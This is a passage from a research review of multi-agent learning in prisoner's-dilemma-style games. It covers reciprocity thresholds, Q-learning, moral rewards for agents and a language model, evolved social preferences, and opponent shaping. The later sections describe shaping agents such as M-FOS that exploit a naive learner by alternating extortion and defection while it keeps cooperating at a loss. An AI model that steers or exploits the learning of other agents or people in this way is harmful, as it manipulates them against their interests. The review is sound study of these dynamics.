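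Unequal learning rates can also do harm. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, simulated cooperators who produce a shared resource and defectors who only consume it. The agents learned where to move but could not change type. When the cooperators learned four times as fast as the defectors, they crowded around the resource, and total welfare in one setting was 1,599, compared with 2,199 when agents moved randomly. Because effective cooperativeness could not drift in that model, the result does not contradict Wolfe and Plotkin, but it is a reason not to treat mixed learning rates as a general remedy.

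### Fixed pairs and changing partners

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* measured how often two selfish learners end up cooperating. Each player has one probability of cooperating in the first round and four for later rounds, one for each combination of the two players' previous moves. To learn, a player changes one probability by up to 0.1 and keeps the change if its own payoff goes up. In 100,000 runs from random starting strategies, with b = 2 and c = 1, only about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation. A few learned to take turns, and the vast majority ended in mutual defection.

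The c/b threshold gives a rough idea of why success is so rare. With these payoffs, each player needs a partner whose degree of reciprocity is above one half. If p and q are uniformly random, one in eight reactive strategies meets this condition, so both players in a pair start out meeting it only once in 64 times. In all other pairs, at least one player begins by learning to cooperate less. The experiment used richer strategies and more extreme starting values, so this calculation can't reproduce the 6%.

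The same kind of selfish learning can have the opposite result if players keep changing partners. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, compared fixed and changing partners among 1,000 gradient learners. Mutual cooperation gave each player a payoff of 3 and mutual defection gave each 1, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner 0. In fixed pairs, the average payoff ended close to 1. When they reshuffled the whole population after every learning step, the average first fell and then climbed, with some setbacks, to 3, by which point everyone cooperated.

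Players in this model spread their learning over many partners, but reciprocity still works within each encounter because an encounter lasts 10,000 rounds on average. A player has plenty of time to reward or punish what its partner does, and it moves on only after making one small change to its strategy. The result therefore conflicts only at first sight with the economic theory, in which an altruist who keeps changing partners has little influence on them and so loses its advantage.

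Reshuffling partners within groups only slightly larger than two did not reliably produce cooperation, and McAvoy and colleagues found no simple rule for how large a group must be. In large enough groups, players also learned to cooperate without exact gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the good ones. In a harder game, where a pair did best by taking turns defecting for an average payoff of 4 each, fixed pairs mostly defected, while players in large mixed groups learned to alternate.

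### A partner that learns for efficiency and fairness

Changing one player's objective can also help a fixed pair cooperate. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* gives one of the two players a social preference, using a rule the researchers call fairness-mediated team learning. When the players' payoffs are close, this player keeps a change in strategy if it raises their total. When the payoffs are far apart, it keeps the change if it narrows the gap. The chance that the player aims for the higher total falls gradually as the gap grows. With b = 2 and c = 1, it is about 61% at a gap of 0.1 points and about 1% at a gap of 0.3.

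With one fair-minded player in the pair, most runs ended in mutual cooperation, although the other player was as selfish as before. The pair could even leave always-defect when both started there, which two selfish learners never did. At always-defect the payoffs are equal but low, so the fair-minded player accepts changes that make it cooperate occasionally, even though they lower its own payoff. Once it cooperates mainly in response to cooperation, the selfish partner gains by cooperating too, and each leads the other to cooperate more.

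Both parts of the preference are necessary. A player who cared only about the total tended to become an unconditional cooperator, and its selfish partner learned to exploit it. A player who cared only about fairness got equal but low payoffs. Combining fairness with selfishness worked about as badly as pairing two selfish learners. In terms of the threshold, caring about the total gets the player to start cooperating, and caring about fairness makes it stop when its partner takes advantage, which keeps its degree of reciprocity high.

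The researchers then let the learning rules compete. Players met in random pairs, adjusted their strategies for a set number of steps, and were more likely to pass on their rule if it had earned them more. With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning won, because the fair-minded players had lost out by cooperating early and had not yet benefited from it. Between about 20 and 60 steps, whichever rule was already common enough tended to win. Beyond about 60, the fair-minded rule took over even if only one player in a thousand had it at the start.

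Selfish learning therefore wins out when learning rules change about as fast as strategies do, but not when they change more slowly. A developer who compared the selfish and fair-minded objectives after a short training run would pick the selfish one. In any mixed pair, the selfish learner does at least as well as its partner, but selfish learning can still die out because a fair-minded learner earns more from a selfish partner than another selfish learner would. The altruists in the economists' worked example spread for the same reason, but their partners had to see their preference, whereas partners in this model respond only to behavior.

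The fair-minded rule does not win in every game. Selfish learning can persist in games where two selfish learners already reach the highest combined payoff. This is true even if one player gets the larger share, because selection by average payoff depends on a pair's total, not on how the pair divides it.

To see whether people learn selfishly, the same study revisited an experiment in which 60 students played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, unaware that their opponent was a computer program. In every version of the program, a student earned the most by cooperating in each round. In a strongly extortionate version, the student's gain over mutual defection was only a third of the program's. In a strongly generous version, the program took most of the loss when cooperation failed. Cooperating more raised a student's earnings by the same amount in these two versions.

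Students began by cooperating 31.3% of the time with both programs. By the last three rounds, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous program but only 33.3% with the extortionate one. A selfish learner would have learned to cooperate equally with both. The difference disappeared when the experimenters told participants they were playing a computer, so it probably reflects a reluctance to let another person take an unfair share. Whether a partner's reciprocity increases a learner's cooperation thus depends on the learner's social preference as well as on the c/b threshold.

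### How cooperators lose the ability to retaliate

When players copy successful strategies instead of adjusting their own, cooperation tends to rise and fall. In Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's 1992 simulations, described in the first section, tit-for-tat occasionally spread enough for generous tit-for-tat to follow. Sigmund told the magazine Discover that he did not want to suggest such generosity was the usual outcome. Generous players could also spread only after harsher ones had, just as a period of near tit-for-tat precedes generosity in Wolfe and Plotkin's model.

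Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, considered only three strategies, always-defect, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate. Successful strategies spread in a finite population, and random mutations occasionally bring back those that have died out. The population cycles from always-defect to tit-for-tat to always-cooperate and back to always-defect.

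The step from tit-for-tat to always-cooperate is the hardest to notice. The two strategies earn the same while nobody defects, as in the ten-round test, so chance alone can make unconditional cooperators common. If players occasionally make mistakes, unconditional cooperators have an advantage because they never get into cycles of retaliation.

In the first section's game, with b = 3 and c = 1, if a share a of the population always cooperates and the rest play tit-for-tat, everyone earns 2 points a round. Over a long game, a newcomer who always defects earns 3 a round from the unconditional cooperators and almost nothing from the others, or about 3a on average. Defectors can therefore invade once a exceeds 2/3, which is when the population's average degree of reciprocity, 1 − a, falls below 1/3, or c/b. A gradient learner starts to cooperate less at the same threshold.

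The cooperation rate is 100% the whole way there, so only a test with defecting partners would reveal the change.

A similar hidden change among defectors can lead toward cooperation. One version of tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner. In a population of defectors it always defects and earns zero like everyone else, so it too can become common by chance. If an ordinary tit-for-tat player then appears, the two take turns cooperating and defecting, and each averages 1 point a round, so cooperation becomes advantageous in a population where nobody had cooperated before.

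No strategy is permanently safe from this kind of erosion, as *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* argues. How much of the time a population cooperates depends on its circumstances. In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) found that evolving strategies could settle on either cooperation or defection, depending partly on the mutation rate, the rate at which new players replaced old ones and the length of players' memory. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) argues that more mutation can help cooperation.

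Wolfe and Plotkin's mixed population avoids the cycle because its players adjust their forgiveness by small amounts. An exploiter affects them immediately, so they can become less forgiving before exploiters take over. Players who can only copy one of three fixed strategies can't adjust gradually.

### Q-learners and the effect of chance

The players discussed so far could work out, or at least test reliably, whether a new strategy would earn more. Reinforcement learners have to find out from the rewards they happen to receive. Q-learning, one of the best-known methods, keeps a table that estimates the long-run reward for each action in each situation. After every move, the learner shifts the relevant estimate towards what it just experienced. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random to learn about it.

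Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, applied this method when most reinforcement learning research involved either a single agent or agents whose interests coincided. Tanabe and Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, cite it among several early studies in which pairs of learners often ended in mutual defection. They attribute this to exploration, because a learner that is trying out different actions can look random to its partner, and the best reply to a random player is to defect.

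If a tit-for-tat player chooses at random in a share e of the rounds, its degree of reciprocity drops from 1 to 1 − e. When c/b is one half, it can explore in up to half of all rounds and still make cooperation worthwhile for its partner. But a new Q-learner explores a lot and hasn't yet learned tit-for-tat, so its partner is likely to learn first that cooperation isn't worthwhile.

Mistakes can also get two learners out of mutual defection. In Tanabe and Masuda's model, each player has an aspiration level that slowly follows its payoffs. A player repeats its last action if the payoff was above this level and tends to switch if it was below. Mutual defection pays each player 2, and mutual cooperation pays each 4. Two defecting players whose aspiration levels start below 2 will keep defecting forever, as long as neither makes a mistake.

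If one of two defecting players cooperates by accident, its partner gets 5 and starts to expect more than 2. Mutual defection now disappoints the partner, so it tries cooperating, which gives the first player 5 and raises its expectations too. Within a few rounds, neither is content with 2, so both switch to cooperation and stay there because they each get 4. This works only if expectations adjust slowly, by less than about 18% of the difference between payoff and expectation each round. Otherwise, the partner's expectations fall too far when its own attempt at cooperation goes unrewarded.

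How much ordinary Q-learners cooperate depends heavily on their settings. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) maps what happens when two of them play the prisoner's dilemma with different learning rates and weights on future rewards. Some combinations lead to high cooperation, some to low and some to none. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) studies a variant of Q-learning in which the chance of choosing an action rises smoothly with its estimated value. Cooperation there can be temporary, and the paper also describes oscillations and states that last a long time but not permanently.

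Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, asked what makes such learners cooperate when they remember one round. A learner's estimates fluctuate even when its partner's strategy stays the same, because it updates them from a limited number of rewards. These fluctuations doubled the final rate of cooperation, to as much as 80%. This result agrees with Wolfe and Plotkin's finding that noise can restore cooperation in a population with equal learning rates, but not with their finding that an isolated pair of noisy gradient learners still defects. The two kinds of learner respond to noise differently, so results for one don't reliably apply to the other. Barfuss and Meylahn also found a trade-off between how likely the learners are to end up cooperating and how long they take to do so.

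## Simulated agents that are rewarded for others' payoffs

An agent whose reward includes its partner's payoff can still become more or less cooperative as it trains among other learners. In some experiments the reward stays fixed and only the behaviour changes, while in others an outer process also adjusts the reward. A developer who inspected only the reward function would see changes to the reward but miss changes in behaviour.

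### Moral and selfish learners in one population

*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) trained nine types of learners together, each type with a different reward. One type was selfish, four prosocial, and four antisocial opposites of the prosocial ones, such as an aggressive type that earned 5 points whenever it defected. Each population had 16 learners, eight of one type and one of each of the others. They played the prisoner's dilemma from the first section with one point added to every payoff, so cooperating still lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 3.

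In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw every other agent's last action, picked one of them as a partner and played a single round. The rewards never changed, but the agents kept learning whom to pick and how to play. The table gives average results over 20 runs for the populations with a prosocial majority.

| Majority type | Its reward in each round | Cooperation in the whole population at the end | Cooperation by the one selfish agent |
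|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Own payoff + partner's payoff | About 70% | Falls to about 10% |
| Kind | 5 for cooperating | About 70% | Mostly defects |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting on a partner whose last move was to cooperate | About 60% | Mostly defects |
| Equality | 1 if both earn the same, 0 if one earns everything | Below 60% | About 40% |

A utilitarian agent has w = 1, so it gains by cooperating with anyone, as a kind agent does. Neither type gives a selfish partner much reason to cooperate. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* reports a similar asymmetry in a model with reputations: a defecting majority led the minority to defect, but a cooperating majority did not lead it to cooperate.

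Equality agents get their full reward from mutual defection as well as from mutual cooperation, so they do best by matching their partner's move. They cooperated about 40% of the time, and the selfish agent came to cooperate about as often. Tennant and colleagues think the selfish agent was responding to how often its partners cooperated. But in the simple models of the last section, whether cooperating benefits an agent depends only on how strongly its partner reciprocates, so the equality agents' reciprocity is a plausible alternative explanation. The equality agents' population still did less well overall, because they reached equal payoffs as often by both defecting as by both cooperating.

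The deontological agents ended with the lowest material payoff of any type, although they did very well by their own reward. They learned very early to cooperate almost all the time, but they also learned to pick antisocial partners. They lose reward only when they defect on a cooperator, and an agent that always picks defectors has almost no chance to do that. The defectors exploited them repeatedly, and the aggressive agents in their population earned especially high payoffs.

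Cooperation in the kind agents' population also dipped unexpectedly, from a high rate early on to about 60% around episode 9,000, before returning to 70%. During the dip, the kind agents themselves defected more, even though their reward for cooperating was unchanged. Tennant and colleagues link this to a period in which defectors were more likely to attract partners. A test at that point would have suggested that the reward had failed, but the kind agents went on to cooperate almost fully.

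### Punishment and the return of free-riding

Nobody penalised the agents that exploited the deontological agents, so the exploiters had no reason to stop. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) let agents punish one another. Populations of five learners played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for ten rounds per episode. After each round, agents could give up 10 points to take 3 points from another agent, and they got some of the 10 back if their target had just defected.

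Whether a population learned to cooperate depended on how much agents were refunded for punishing defectors. With a refund of 7 points, an agent still lost 3 by punishing a defector, and no population learned to cooperate because none learned to punish. Public reputations and a free choice of partners did not help. With a refund of 12 points, an agent gained 2 by punishing a defector, and every population learned to cooperate. Agents that leave the punishing to others are called second-order free-riders, and in this experiment only a direct reward for punishing defectors overcame this free-riding.

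Even with that reward, cooperation took time to develop when agents could punish only their own partners. At first they often punished cooperators, which discouraged cooperation. After about 140 episodes they began to learn that punishing defectors increased their reward, and around episode 350 cooperation rose quickly. Soon few defectors were left to punish, and punishing a cooperator reduced the punisher's reward by the full 10 points. The agents therefore punished less and less, and the remaining defectors had little reason to change.

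Cooperation levelled off and then, after about episode 750, began to fluctuate. Temporary rises in cooperation were followed by more free-riding, which brought back punishment and then cooperation. The cycle resembles the one in which tit-for-tat gives way to always-cooperate, because in both cases successful deterrence leaves fewer defectors to punish. A fall in punishment therefore doesn't prove that agents have become less ready to punish. The fluctuations were small, but they were averaged over 20 runs, which could hide larger swings in individual populations.

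When agents could choose their partners, the fluctuations disappeared. Agents preferred cooperators and those who punished defectors, so these partners played more often. Letting uninvolved agents punish raised cooperation further, but these populations kept punishing some cooperators, which offset part of the gain. Populations with both kinds of punishment earned the least, even though they cooperated the most.

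The 2,000 episodes in this study may also be too few to show such a system's long-run behaviour. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, modelled cooperators and defectors who might or might not punish, and found that the population's behaviour could still change qualitatively after a very long time.

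### Moral rewards for a language model

Researchers can also train a language model on rewards of this kind. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, using the same payoffs as in their population study. In the prompt, they listed the payoffs and both players' last moves, and asked for the action that would earn the most points. They never named the game, and called the two actions "action1" and "action2". The model lost 6 points for any other answer.

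They trained the model for 1,000 episodes with each of four rewards. The deontological penalty was now 3 points instead of 5. The middle columns of the table show the immediate gain from cooperating instead of defecting, which follows from the definitions of the rewards. The last column describes what the model learned when its partner was a fixed tit-for-tat player.

| Reward | Gain from cooperating after partner cooperated | Gain from cooperating after partner defected | What the model learned |
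|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | −1 | −1 | To defect nearly always |
| Deontological penalty | +3 | 0 | Hardly ever to defect on a cooperator, and to cooperate in general |
| Utilitarian (both payoffs) | +2 | +2 | To cooperate |
| Own payoff with deontological penalty | +2 | −1 | To cooperate half the time, while avoiding defection on cooperators |

As in the ten-round test, defecting is a poor strategy against tit-for-tat over many rounds. The training probably credited each move only with its immediate reward, so later retaliation didn't count against a defection. The moral rewards avoid this problem by rewarding cooperation immediately. The combined reward favours tit-for-tat, which fits the 50% cooperation rate, because two tit-for-tat players who start from random moves also cooperate half the time on average.

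The deontological reward is the same whether the model forgives a defection or retaliates. In training, the model learned to cooperate in general, but in later tests against a random partner, it mostly defected after its partner defected. Further training could change how forgiving the model is without changing its reward.

The researchers also trained two copies of the model against each other. With the selfish and deontological rewards, the results were similar to those against tit-for-tat, while models with the other two rewards defected slightly more. Co-training over 1,000 episodes therefore weakened cooperation only a little as long as the moral reward stayed in place.

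A selfish strategy was also partly reversible. In another experiment, the model trained on its own payoff for 500 episodes and then on a deontological or utilitarian reward for 500 more. It became more cooperative, including when its partner was another learning model, though by the end of training it cooperated less than a model with a moral reward from the start. In later tests the two kinds of model played similarly. The change came from deliberately switching the reward, not from drift. The researchers did not test the opposite order, which would have shown how long the effects of moral training last once the model is rewarded only for its own payoff.

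Other tests suggest that the model had learned something narrower than concern for its partner. Tennant and colleagues tested it on a game in which each player earned 4 if both defected and 1 if both cooperated. The utilitarian model still nearly always cooperated, although this lowered the total payoff it had been trained to maximise. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the selfish model appeared highly moral and the moral models appeared worse, because all of them kept choosing the same names as before. With two new names, the models mostly kept their strategies, but they may have been relying on the order of the names.

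### When the reward itself evolves

A reward can also change during training. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used simulated evolution to find agents' social preferences. Earlier, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues had written an aversion to unequal payoffs into agents' rewards by hand, which helped the agents cooperate.

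The experiments used two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which five players move around a grid collecting apples worth one point each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so players who pick too fast leave less for everyone. Players can also give up one point to fine another player 50 points.

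Each agent had two neural networks: a policy network that chose its actions and a small reward network that represented its social preference. The reward network received a running average of each player's payoffs, with a memory of roughly 40 steps, and turned these averages into a bonus or penalty. The agent's total reward was its own payoff plus this bonus or penalty.

On the fast timescale, the policy network learned by reinforcement to earn as much total reward as possible, while the reward network stayed fixed. On the slow timescale, evolution changed the reward network. After at least four million steps of play, the weights of successful reward networks could replace those of less successful ones, with occasional random changes of up to 0.1. Success was measured by material payoff, so a reward network could not spread merely by giving its agent large bonuses.

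In some runs, the researchers drew five players at random from a population of 50, and in others they grouped players by how cooperative they had recently been. They also compared giving each agent its own reward network with having all five players in a game share one. They scored a shared network by the group's total payoff, while policies still competed on individual payoffs.

| Reward network | Matching | Group's payoff |
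|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| None | By cooperativeness | The same |
| One per agent | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent | By cooperativeness | Very high |
| Shared by all five players | Random | As high as with matching by cooperativeness |

When agents were matched at random and each had its own reward network, an agent that cleaned gave up apples while the other four benefited from its work. A reward network that encouraged cleaning therefore lowered its agent's score relative to the others, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the networks evolved to be selfish. The economic theory of hidden preferences also predicts selfishness under random matching. When players were instead grouped by cooperativeness, those who cleaned benefited from one another's work. This grouping had no effect without reward networks,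 because the agents then had no social preference for evolution to strengthen.

Players that shared a network did not need honest signals of cooperativeness. None could gain an advantage over the others in its game by having a more selfish preference, and the networks that spread were those that helped the whole group. Developers who each adjusted their own agent's reward to raise that agent's score would be closer to the unsuccessful condition, which had separate networks and random matching. To reproduce the successful condition, they would have to agree on a common reward and judge it by everyone's total payoff.

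The preferences that evolved also differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other players' payoffs rewarding. In Harvest, agents seem to have needed a more complicated preference, perhaps to stop others from taking too many apples. These results depended on agents knowing exactly what the others had earned, which they rarely would outside a simulation.

*Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) uses the same two timescales, but in its model evolution changes how players learn within their lifetimes. The paper suggests extending this approach to reinforcement learners that adjust their learning rates to the dilemma they face.

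### Which moral types survive

A population's preferences can also change because some types of agent die out. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) simulated 100 agents with different moral dispositions. In runs without learning, the most self-sacrificing agents died more often and had fewer offspring, so the most sacrificial behaviour disappeared.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, used agents based on language models and got a more favourable result for altruists. Most of their runs used GPT-5-mini. The agents lived in a text-based hunter-gatherer world, where they could gather plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob, fight and reproduce. Animals provided more food than plants, but hunting was dangerous and worked better in groups.

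Each agent's prompt gave it one of four moral types. Universal agents cared about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who shared their concern for others, kin-focused agents about their family, and selfish agents only about themselves. Children inherited their parent's type exactly, and agents checked their plans against their type before acting. This design discouraged agents from drifting away from their type, so the main change was in how common each type was. Every run began with two agents of each type, and the table shows in how many runs each type still had living members at step 80.

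| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types visible, plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Types visible, scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types visible, less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types invisible | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When agents could not see each other's types, universal agents survived in every run and selfish agents in none. The simulation hid only the type labels. Agents still saw and remembered what others did, so aggression soon revealed which agents were selfish. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the theory that hidden preferences favour selfishness. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and lost useful partners, which universal agents avoided because they helped everyone.

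Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal morality does best when it is hard to judge others. Their counts support this only in part, because reciprocal agents survived more often than universal ones when there was less time to talk. The number of runs is also very small. At the one-in-two survival rate suggested by the first setting, universal agents would survive all four runs with invisible types about one time in 16. Selfish agents survived in a quarter of the runs in the first setting, and at that rate they would die out in all four runs nearly a third of the time.

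The definition of selfishness also matters. Children started life with very little health and usually needed food from a parent, but selfish agents gave their children no care. They may have failed partly because of this neglect rather than because of how they treated other adults. Artificial agents that spread when developers copy them would not have this disadvantage.

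## Experiments with learners that steer their partners' learning

Two selfish learners usually end up defecting against each other. If one of them uses opponent shaping, which takes account of how the other learns, the other may end up cooperating instead. In some experiments, it keeps cooperating while the shaping agent defects. Nearly all the agents in these experiments remain selfish throughout, so the changes in how much they cooperate come from the agents they learn alongside.

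### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first method of this kind, known as LOLA. Unlike a naive learner, a LOLA agent assumes that the partner is about to learn too, and maximises its payoff after the partner's next learning step:

V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2), where Δθ2 = η × ∂V2/∂θ2.

Here θ1 and θ2 are the numbers that define the two strategies, such as p and q for a reactive player, and V1 and V2 are the players' expected payoffs. Δθ2 is the step the partner will take if it is a naive learner, and η is the size of that step. Since V2 depends on both strategies, the agent can change Δθ2 by changing θ1.

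For small steps, the agent changes its strategy in proportion to

∂V1/∂θ1 + η × (∂V1/∂θ2) × (∂²V2/∂θ1∂θ2).

The first term is the naive learner's update. The second adds the indirect effect from the economists' worked example, which naive learners ignore. In this second term, ∂V1/∂θ2 is how much the agent gains when its partner's strategy changes, and the last factor is how the agent's strategy affects the direction in which the partner learns.

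In the prisoner's dilemma, the second term pushes the agent towards tit-for-tat, because a selfish partner learns to cooperate only if the agent's degree of reciprocity is above c/b. Suppose both players in the first section's game (b = 3, c = 1) start at p = q = 0.5. Neither responds to the other, so a naive learner loses 0.5 points for each unit by which it raises p or q, and it lowers both. A LOLA agent also benefits from raising p or lowering q, because either change makes it more reciprocal, which makes its partner's next learning step more cooperative. The second term is +4.5η for p and −4.5η for q. With η = 0.2, the totals are +0.4 for p and −1.4 for q, and the agent moves towards (1, 0), which is tit-for-tat. If η is below 1/9, the second term is too small to offset the 0.5-point loss from raising p, so p falls as well.

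Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents on the iterated prisoner's dilemma in 50 runs. Each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 0 and its partner −3. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time. LOLA agents that had to estimate the terms of their update formula from sampled games averaged −1.17.

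LOLA agents also played Coins, the grid game from the first section, in which taking only coins of one's own colour counts as cooperation. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. That figure dropped to about 60% when each agent had to infer its partner's strategy from the partner's moves instead of reading its parameters directly.

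A LOLA agent also changes what a naive partner learns. When the two played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the LOLA agent ended with −1.28 a round and the naive learner with −1.54. Both scored higher than two naive learners playing each other.

### When both sides shape

LOLA assumes that the partner is naive, which is false if the partner also uses LOLA. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) call this an inconsistency in the method. The inconsistency did little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, where two LOLA agents earned more than any other pairing Foerster and colleagues tried. In other games, it can leave both agents worse off than if they had been naive.

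Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, give the example of a tandem whose two riders face in opposite directions. One pedals with force x and the other with force y. Each finds it easier to pedal forwards, but then they work against each other. With the signs changed so that higher is better, the first rider's payoff is

2x − (x + y)²,

and the second rider's is 2y − (x + y)².

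Two naive learners stop adjusting their forces when x + y = 1, because neither can then gain by changing its own force. Letcher and colleagues call such a point a stable fixed point, which roughly means that small disturbances don't set off further change. If both riders push equally there, each gets a payoff of 0.

A LOLA rider at this point pushes harder because it expects its partner to ease off in response. Its partner does the same, so both push harder. With a step size of 0.1, they settle where x + y is 4/3, and if they push equally, each gets −0.44. They would do best by pushing less than naive learners do, for a total of 0.5 and a payoff of 0.25 each. Letcher and colleagues show that at any step size, LOLA can only settle at outcomes that are worse for both riders, and they call its behaviour "arrogant".

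Mutual shaping therefore made agents more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma and less cooperative in the tandem game. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent influences its partner by rewarding cooperation, which benefits the partner. In the tandem game, an agent can influence its partner only by pushing harder, which hurts the partner.

One remedy, LookAhead, predicts the partner's next step but assumes the agent can't influence it. It settles at stable fixed points, but two LookAhead agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Letcher and colleagues combined LookAhead with LOLA in stable opponent shaping (SOS), which reduces LOLA's shaping term when it opposes the LookAhead update too strongly or when the agents are close to a fixed point. In their experiments, SOS played tit-for-tat as well as LOLA did and always outperformed LOLA on the tandem game. Willi and colleagues instead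 tried to make each agent's assumption about the other's learning correct.

### Steering over many updates

LOLA accounts for only the partner's next update, but it can take many updates before a change in the partner benefits the agent that caused it. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the partner's whole course of learning as a single long game. In its method, M-FOS, the agent steering the partner, called the shaper, chooses a strategy for one episode, the partner updates its own, and the shaper chooses again. The shaper learns from its total payoff over all the episodes, so it can accept early losses that change the partner in ways that bring the shaper higher payoffs later. It doesn't need to know the partner's learning rule, because it finds out by trial and error how the partner responds.

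M-FOS has separate parts for playing the game and for steering the partner. A later method, Shaper, combines them in one recurrent neural network, a kind of network that carries a memory forward. The network's inputs show what has just happened in the current episode, while its memory persists across episodes and tracks how the partner is changing (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*).

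Against a naive learner in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat. Once the partner cooperates enough, M-FOS alternates between outright defection and an extortion-like strategy. The table shows average payoffs per round on the scale used for LOLA, where each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The first two rows come from Foerster and colleagues, and the third comes from Lu and colleagues.

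| Learning beside the naive learner | Naive learner's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | −1.54 | −1.28 |
| M-FOS | −2.14 | −0.51 |

The naive learner benefits from playing with a LOLA agent, but playing with M-FOS leaves it worse off than if it had always defected. This is possible because the naive learner changes its strategy slowly. When M-FOS starts to defect, the learner keeps cooperating for a while and loses points each time. M-FOS then switches back to a strategy that rewards cooperation before the learner stops cooperating altogether.

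Extortionate strategies, which Press and Dyson described in 2012, are less harsh. They make cooperation the partner's best reply but keep the larger share of the gain. One example in the first section's game is (0.6, 0), which cooperates 60% of the time after the partner cooperates and never after the partner defects. A partner that always cooperates then earns 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 a round, and the extortioner earns 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. If the partner always defects, both get nothing. The extortioner's degree of reciprocity is 0.6, well above the threshold of one third, so a selfish partner learns to cooperate even though it receives only a quarter of the total.

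Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS settled on something close to this kind of extortion when its partner could see its next strategy and choose the best reply. A partner that reacts this quickly never keeps cooperating against its own interest, so M-FOS has to leave it some benefit. A shaper can take more from a partner that learns more slowly.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation of how selfish agents move from extortion to cooperation. An agent that takes account of its partner's learning does best against a naive learner by extorting it. To do that, it must reward its partner's cooperation, which a plain defector never does. When two such agents meet, each tries to make the other cooperate, and both become more cooperative. Agents therefore need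 to train with both naive learners and each other, because they learn to extort by playing against naive learners and to cooperate by playing against each other.

The gradient formulas for small repeated games show how the second step can work. Suppose two players both start at (0.6, 0). At first they defect against each other and earn nothing. But each has a degree of reciprocity of 0.6, so each would gain by cooperating more often. Under naive learning, p rises in proportion to how often the partner cooperates, and q in proportion to how often it defects. For two identical players, it follows that

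(1 − p)² + q²

stays constant, here at 0.16. The players become more forgiving first and more reliable later, until p reaches 1 and q reaches 0.4. They then cooperate in every round. On the way, their degree of reciprocity never falls below 0.43, so cooperating more always pays.

Harsher extortioners end up cooperating less. If both start at (0.5, 0), they become more forgiving, which lowers their degree of reciprocity to one third. They stop there, cooperating in only about a third of all rounds. So extortion can be a good starting point for cooperation, but only if it is mild enough.

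Researchers who use this route usually have to decide which agents will learn naively and which will shape their partners' learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary training could produce agents that do both. Their agents were small recurrent networks that could see the full history of the current 100-round episode. Within an episode, such an agent can adapt to its partner in context, much as a naive learner would. Training changes the agent's weights more slowly, between episodes, and through it the agent can learn to exploit other agents' adaptation.

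Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents received no information about which kind of partner they had. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave its partner 2.

Few random strategies reciprocate enough to pass the c/b threshold, so the fixed partners mostly rewarded defection. The learning agents still came to cooperate with one another under two training methods, in results averaged over ten random starting points. One method was A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The other, which the researchers call predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict how a game will continue and favours the moves with the best predicted payoffs.

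Two changes to the set-up led to mutual defection instead:

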